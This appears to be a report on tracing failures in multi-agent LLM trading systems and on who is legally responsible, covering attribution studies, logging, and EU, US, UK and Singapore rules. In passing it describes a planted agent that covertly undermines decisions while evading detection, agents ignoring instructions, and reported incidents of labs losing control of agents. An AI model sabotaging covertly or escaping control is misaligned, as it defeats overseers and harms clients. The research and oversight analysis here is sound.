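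High scores on planted faults don't carry over to natural ones. Zhu and Pu tested their five models on the natural failures from Chen and colleagues, and the models found the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of them. Zhu and Pu had shortened long inputs, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat. Chen and colleagues' own scores are for an investigator that knows the task's correct answer. Without that answer, the scores fall to 60.6% for finding the agent and 27.6% for finding the step.

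Inserting an error into a run can also leave unrelated clues to the error's location. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting an error into successful ones. Xu and Gao found that in runs from one of its systems, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the logs. Small models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the error.

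*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on the original Who&When logs, its method identifies the step that caused a failure more accurately than the methods it was compared with, but much less accurately than it identifies the agent.

Part of the shortfall may come from the reference answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models score poorly because the tests accept only one cause. A failure can have several, as the wrong trade shows. Experts also disagree with each other. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same point in a run 74% of the time. Even so, models score far below 74% on most natural failures, so a fund should treat a model's answer as a possible cause to investigate.

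### What the record must contain

A fund needs detailed records to find the cause of a failure, whatever records the law requires it to keep. In Zhu and Pu's workflows, one component selects the wrong customer order or document, later components act on that choice correctly, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. They first showed the models only the fields that fit two common logging standards. The models detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. In about 99% of their answers, they named the step where the damage appeared.

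Zhu and Pu then removed one kind of information at a time from the full record. Without the content of decisions, no model found the origin of any failure. This is partly a result of the test design, because the faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in the decision. Removing the sources behind decisions lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 points. Removing tool inputs and results did not lower accuracy for four of the five models, probably because the extra detail had led them to pick later steps. A fund might therefore show an investigating model less than it stores, but it should still store the tool results, since the wrong trade began with a tool result.

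For that trade, the record would need these entries:

| Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Everything each agent received, exactly as it received it | Could the analyst agent see the report's date? |
| The versions of the model, prompt, tools and settings at that step | Did the risk agent's instructions include checking sources? |
| The routing decision and the alternatives | Why did no second analyst read the report? |
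| Each tool call with its raw result, source and time | Did the search return the old report, or did the analyst choose it? |
| Any approval, with the evidence on the approver's screen | Could the approver have noticed the problem? |
| The broker's confirmation | Did the fund buy what the agents ordered? |

Chen and colleagues found that step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were missing.

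The exact display matters because it can influence the agent's choice. In the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Someone who had only the full market data might conclude that the agents had judged the third asset to be better. The same researchers match each past action to the prompt template and settings used at that turn, not the current ones. If the fund has since told its risk agent to check sources, judging an earlier action by the current prompt would make it look as if the agent had ignored that instruction.

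Sometimes even a detailed record is consistent with two different origins of a failure. Zhu and Pu created such cases and told five models to answer "insufficient evidence". Two of the models still named a single origin every time. Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and in none when instructed to rule out the alternatives first. Before relying on a model to investigate failures, the fund should test it on a few cases where the record doesn't establish a single origin.

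### Why a full record may not reproduce the run

*AlphaForgeBench* found that a model can choose different trades on identical data. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 stored trading situations with several leading models and found that some model families chose much more consistently than others. The original model may also be unavailable. Zhu and Pu had to drop one model from their tests because the identity it returned changed between requests. When agents work in parallel, a message that arrives a second later can change what the next agent reads. Web pages and prices also change after the run.

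The fund can still restart the run at a chosen step and give the agents the stored tool results. Chen and colleagues used reruns to test the steps they suspected, which raised their accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%. The stored results are not enough if an agent requests something it did not request in the original run.

Suppose the fund reruns the wrong trade from the analyst's step, 20 times with the old report and 20 times with the new one. The agents buy in 14 runs with the old report and in 2 with the new one, so the old report raised the chance of a purchase from about 10% to about 70%. That is strong evidence that the cache contributed to the wrong trade. But the agents avoided the purchase in six runs despite the old report, so better instructions for the analyst might help too.

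The investigation may not be repeatable either. Payzun and colleagues warn that an LLM judge's scores can change between runs and versions, and *MAESTRO* found that judges given identical inputs disagreed about the cause of a failure. The fund should run the judge more than once and record its version.

### The agents' own accounts

One way to look for the cause of a failure is to ask the agents what went wrong. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents assign responsibility for shared results. Each agent in a pair chose one of nine locations to look for food, where a larger reward came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. The midpoint of the two choices decided the outcome, and each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The study compared 800 agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

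Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller. People who gave more weight to their partner's results when making choices tended to show less of this bias (a correlation of −0.25). Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it shrank to −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, after the researchers accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. The way an agent assigned responsibility was therefore a poor guide to how far it would accommodate its partner. Okada and colleagues caution against relying on agents' reports of responsibility for oversight.

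However, agents that took more risk than their partner also accepted more responsibility. This link was weaker after losses than after successes, the opposite of the pattern in people, so the agents' reports were less informative when something had gone wrong. The study tested one model, Llama 3.3 70B, in a simple two-player game, so a trading team on newer models might behave differently.

Agents' accounts can still help if the fund collects them separately. In the trading test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, each of the twelve agents reviewed its own work and what it had seen of the others', then voted privately. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the votes identified the planted fault in 85.3% of runs, compared with 53.9% for a single judge. The comparison somewhat favours the votes, because each run had one culprit and the tally always named exactly one, while the judge could lose a point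 by naming a second. The votes also used 14 times as many tokens.

When the agents read each other's reviews before voting, accuracy fell by 49 points with two of the three models tested. The data feed contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated after the simulated day, and most reviews mentioned it. Many agents kept the real culprit on their ballot but added the analyst that used the feed, so that analyst got at least as many votes as the culprit. Letting the agents question one another recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The fund should therefore save each agent's account before any agent sees another's.

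Neither the agents nor the single judge could reliably find a bullish researcher that pretended to argue for an investment while undermining it. When agents questioned each other, the votes identified it in only 3 of 51 runs. Such an agent writes plausible arguments and would probably explain them plausibly too. The fund has a better chance of finding it by replaying past cases with that agent removed or replaced and comparing the decisions.

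## Deciding who answers for the harm

A firm can learn what to repair by finding the step that failed, but that does not settle who pays for the loss, and nobody can sue or fine an agent.

Suppose an investment firm uses the small fund's three agents to manage $1 million for a client, and all three run on another company's model. The agents' instructions forbid borrowing, but the broker lets the account hold positions worth four times its own money, and nobody at the firm has asked for a lower limit. One morning the analyst agent misreads thousands as millions in a company's results. Within nine minutes, the trader agent has bought $4 million of that company's shares. Nobody approved the purchase, and the employee on duty, who is watching six such systems, opens the alert after the last order has filled. By the close, the shares have fallen 20% and the client has lost $800,000.

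### Four meanings of "responsible"

What caused the loss is a question of fact, which a good trace may answer. Here the model misread a number, and the missing limit turned a poor purchase into a ruinous one. Whoever is legally liable must compensate the client. Whoever owes a duty to a regulator must run the business to a required standard or risk a fine or the loss of a licence. Someone must also explain to the client, the regulator or a court what happened and why the firm's controls allowed it.

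The party that causes a loss, the party that must explain it and the party liable for it can all be different. The model helped cause the loss but cannot pay for it. The employee on duty may have to explain the morning's events without being liable for them. If the shares had risen by 20%, the client would have gained $800,000 and had nothing to claim. The firm's controls would still have been just as poor, and its regulator could still have acted.

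### Automated orders and automated advice

The best-known American precedent dates from 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital started using new code in the program that sent its orders to the market. A technician had copied the code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, an old function became active again and kept sending orders without detecting that earlier ones had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

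In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million under its market access rule, although nobody had approved those trades. The settlement named no individual. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check just before orders left the firm and for not linking its capital limits to the program. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails containing an error message, and nobody acted on them.

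*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) applied similar reasoning to advice. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice, which a tribunal in British Columbia called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts.

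A firm may also be unable to cancel an automated trade. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a faulty crypto exchange had no right to reverse trades that one company's program had made on it at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer had known, since the program only did what it was coded to do. That method is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because its builder never wrote a rule for the trade in question.

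These cases make it very likely that the investment firm must answer for its agents' order, but they give less guidance on how to divide the loss. Knight lost its own money through its own software, so its case involved no client claiming lost savings and no outside model provider.

### What applies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on that model, and the deployer that uses the system. The investment firm assembled its own agents, so it would probably count as both system provider and deployer.

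The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by what they do and not by how they work. The high-risk list includes judging whether a person is creditworthy but not trading shares. Article 12 requires these systems to keep automatic logs. Under Article 14, their design must let people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to retain the logs they control for at least six months.

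Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept a modified duty to support staff's understanding of AI. The law also left most of the Act's transparency duties in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

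| Applies from | Duty | Effect on the investment firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Support staff's understanding of AI | Applies to the firm now |
| 2 August 2025 | Document general-purpose models | Applies to the model's provider |
| 2 August 2026 | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Matters only if the agents talk to clients |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging, human oversight and deployer duties for listed high-risk uses | None for trading, but would cover decisions on personal loans |
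| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | None |

A firm that starts using its trading agents to assess borrowers would therefore face much heavier duties from December 2027, even if the software stays the same. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. A credit system with a router that keeps learning would need at least a record of each change.

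Older rules cover the trade itself. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade this way to monitor their orders in real time and produce alerts within five seconds. Their compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and direct contact at all times with the people who can cancel all unexecuted orders.

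The regulation thus assumes that people can understand an alert and act on it. This was already hard when algorithms followed fixed formulas. It is harder with language models, because a compliance officer can learn how a model works in general and still have no warning that it is about to misread a column.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they were not careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so the client could not use it to recover the missing $800,000. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal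 on liability for AI, which leaves the client with national law and the contract.

### What applies in the United States

An American firm that manages a client's money is usually an investment adviser, with a fiduciary duty to act with care and not to put its own interests ahead of the client's. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, the firm and client can agree on the scope of the service but cannot waive the duty. The client could argue that a careful adviser would not rely on a prompt to prevent borrowing. That argument seems strong because the firm could have asked its broker for a lower limit at little or no cost.

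The SEC has already penalised advisers for failures in automated systems. In 2011, AXA Rosenberg agreed to pay clients $217 million and a $25 million fine after it concealed an error in the code of its investment model. The concealment was central to the charges, so an adviser that discovers a fault in its agents should tell its clients promptly. In January 2025, Two Sigma settled charges for $90 million over a researcher's changes to live trading models. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) attributes that case to weak internal controls. Neither case involved a language model.

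Under the market access rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight, the broker must apply its own credit and capital limits, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. But those limits mainly protect the broker and the market. The $4 million purchase was within the account's borrowing limit, so the broker may have fully complied with the rule even though the client lost 80% of the money.

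If the firm is a brokerage, it must also follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, with a qualified person in charge of each type of business. FINRA also requires the people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a stock-trading algorithm to register as traders. This requirement assumes that a person makes the changes, so if an agent can rewrite the strategy, as the allocation team's meta agent can, the firm should decide in advance which registered person is responsible for the new version.

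Ruppert, writing for FINRA in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervision traditionally relies on. He says firms are exploring several types of agents, including some that execute trades, and adds that his observations create no new requirements.

FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious about such agents. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, its suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut agents down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. These aren't rules, but a brokerage that lets agents trade without approval should expect FINRA to ask why.

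### What applies in the United Kingdom and Singapore

British law comes closest to requiring a named owner. Under the senior managers regime, financial firms must assign defined areas of their business to named individuals. The Financial Conduct Authority can penalise one of them if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the person was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the person did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

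Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything themselves. The senior manager in charge of trading would therefore not have to read each order. But asking whether software enforced the ban on borrowing seems a reasonable step, and a manager who never asked would have a weak defence.

It is less clear how much else a manager must do. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee quoted an FCA official as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) reports that the committee also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

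The FCA published its expectations for agents on 24 November 2026. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. The investment firm would struggle to meet the last requirement, because its control on borrowing was only a sentence in a prompt. The list does not specify how many tests are enough or what failure rate is acceptable.

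The model's provider could also need FCA authorisation if it offers consumers an agent that gives financial advice or makes payments, even if it calls itself a technology company. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways of delegating to an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits.

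Singapore relies more on guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations restrict an agent's access in advance, choose the points at which a person must approve, and check that those approvals remain effective as people come to trust the system. The last recommendation addresses a problem found in the experiments on reviewers, where people approved many bad actions.

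In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover all financial institutions and apply to AI agents. Each firm's board and senior management would oversee AI risk, and the firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and match each system's controls to its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Breaking the authority's guidelines does not itself lead to a fine, but the authority considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A reviewer at the authority would probably ask the investment firm why a system that could lose a client's savings had the same staffing as five others.

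### Two cases still open

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any related profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation.

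If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would come to only $400,000. Counting each misleading statement to each customer could make them far higher. Still, the orders may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to its stronger safeguards. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case is at an early stage, and these are still allegations. Even a judgment might not help the investment firm much, because OpenAI both built the model and ran the agents.

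The second case concerns the duty to explain. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", while describing its direct effects as minor. It also reported that the government was planning tougher rules for AI. A three-month delay can cause further harm, because a government can't protect data or warn patients about a breach it doesn't know of.

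### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. People are usually to blame only for what they could foresee and control. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from new situations. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

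The investment firm could use this argument because it had forbidden its agents to borrow, and nobody could have predicted that the model would misread that particular table.

One reply is that the firm didn't need to foresee the particular mistake. Anyone who has tested language models knows that they sometimes misread figures and ignore instructions, so the firm could foresee that a bad order would eventually go out, and it could limit the order's size. CFA Institute's post similarly argues that when a system trades by itself, the important decision is how to design it, and accountability shifts to that decision. On this view, the firm made its decisive mistake weeks before the trade, when it left the borrowing limit at four.

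This reply works well when someone has been careless, but less well when everyone took reasonable care. Suppose the firm had capped borrowing, tested thousands of runs without a failure and staffed its monitoring properly, but a one-in-a-million fault still lost the client $50,000. Nobody would deserve much blame for the client's loss.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the debate has conflated several problems. They distinguish blame for harm, the ability to explain one's actions to others, the public accountability of officials, and the duty to prevent harm. A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another. For example, the client might need a compensation fund to recover the $50,000 and a complete trace to explain the trade.

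Matthias therefore seems right that unpredictable agents can cause harm without anyone being much to blame. Someone may still have a duty to pay or explain, because the law often requires both from people who aren't to blame. Employers commonly pay for harm their staff do at work, even if they chose and supervised those staff carefully.

### Supervisors who absorb the blame

The opposite worry is that someone who had little control will be held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that title. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly take the blame for its failures, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and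 the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

The employee on duty is in a similar position. The firm can show a regulator that someone was monitoring the agents and can use the log to show that this person opened the alert too late. But nine minutes for six systems allows only 90 seconds each. The employee also could not have lowered the account's borrowing limit, and disciplining them would not change it.

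An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The case shows why operators can't always be excused, even when their company is also at fault. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly.

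A firm could tell a real supervisor from a nominal one by checking whether the person had enough time to react, saw the information that mattered, could stop the system without asking anyone, and had caught planted errors in earlier tests. The employee on duty did not have enough time to react. The EU requires supervisors to have competence, training and authority, which covers part of this list, but the requirement doesn't mention time and would not apply to trading.

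The British regime addresses Elish's concern differently, by placing responsibility on someone more senior. The senior manager for trading could have paid for more staff or insisted on a lower limit, which makes it fairer to hold that person responsible. But if another department controls the model, the broker account and the budget, the named manager may have little power despite the title and become another crumple zone.

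### Strict liability, insurance, identifiers and named owners

The usual rule for accidents is negligence, under which a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in 1947: a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose a better check would cut the yearly chance of an $800,000 loss from 5% to 1%. It would prevent an average of

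(0.05 − 0.01) × $800,000 = $32,000 a year

Suppose that without a check, a client has a 5% chance of losing $800,000, which is an expected loss of $40,000. A firm that skips the check is negligent if it costs $20,000 a year. If it costs $40,000, skipping it is reasonable, and the client bears the risk.

Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay in both cases. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that the liability rule also affects how much of a risky activity people undertake. Having to pay for every loss gives a firm a financial reason to run fewer agents, which it lacks if it pays only when it is careless.

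Two objections to strict liability are that it could make useful systems too expensive and that it doesn't settle which company should pay. The model's provider can reduce misreadings across thousands of customers but doesn't know how much any of them borrows, while the firm using the model controls the borrowing but can't inspect the model. For trading losses, there is a stronger case for making the firm pay the client, because the firm chose the task and the limits and took the client's money. The firm could then try to recover part of the payment from the provider if the provider hid a known fault in the model.

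In practice the contract may block this. If it caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, and the firm pays $30,000 a year, the firm can recover less than 4% of the $800,000. A firm should read the liability clause before it connects a broker account.

Insurance could ensure that the client is paid even if the firm goes bankrupt. But agents on the same model may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay $1 million. If the failures are independent, the bill will rarely exceed $2 million, but if one faulty model update affects every firm, it could reach $100 million. Insurers would probably cap how much they cover on any one model. They might also demand hard limits and logs, which would give firms a reason to install them before a regulator asks.

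Agent identifiers would help with a narrower problem. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system should carry an identifier that other parties could use to look up information about it. EU financial markets already have something similar, since transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm behind an investment decision. An identifier would be valuable if a customer's agent approached the firm's agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise such agents and establish what they are allowed to do. An identifier would add little in the case of the $4 million purchase, because everyone already knows whose agent placed the order.

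Naming owners is the cheapest of these remedies, and a firm can do it without a new law. CFA Institute's post recommends that firms approve an agent's limits through the same channels as investment policy, and that no single team be able to increase the agent's autonomy. A named owner for the borrowing limit would have had a reason to ask why it was set at four. Naming an owner would not pay the client back, so liability and insurance would still be needed.

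### What each party must be able to show

The table applies this to the $800,000 loss, combining existing duties with what each party would need in a dispute. The details would vary with the country and the contract. If the client had run the agents on an ordinary retail account, as Robinhood's customers do, the client would have taken on most of the deployer's role and usually borne the loss.

| Party | What it answers for | What it must be able to show |
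|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | The model's documentation, its known faults and any promises about its use | What it told the firm about misread figures and ignored instructions; which model version ran that morning; when it learned of any relevant fault and whom it told |
| Deployer (the investment firm and its senior manager) | The order, the client's loss and the controls required by regulators | Who set the borrowing limit and why; what tests it ran before going live; how the agents reached the order; how quickly it stopped them and told the client |
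| Supervisor (the employee on duty) | Doing the assigned job with the time, information and authority available | When the alert appeared and what it displayed; how many systems needed attention; what the employee did next and had the power to do |
| Client | The instructions and information given to the firm | What risk the client agreed to; what the firm explained about the agents' autonomy; the account's value before and after the trade |
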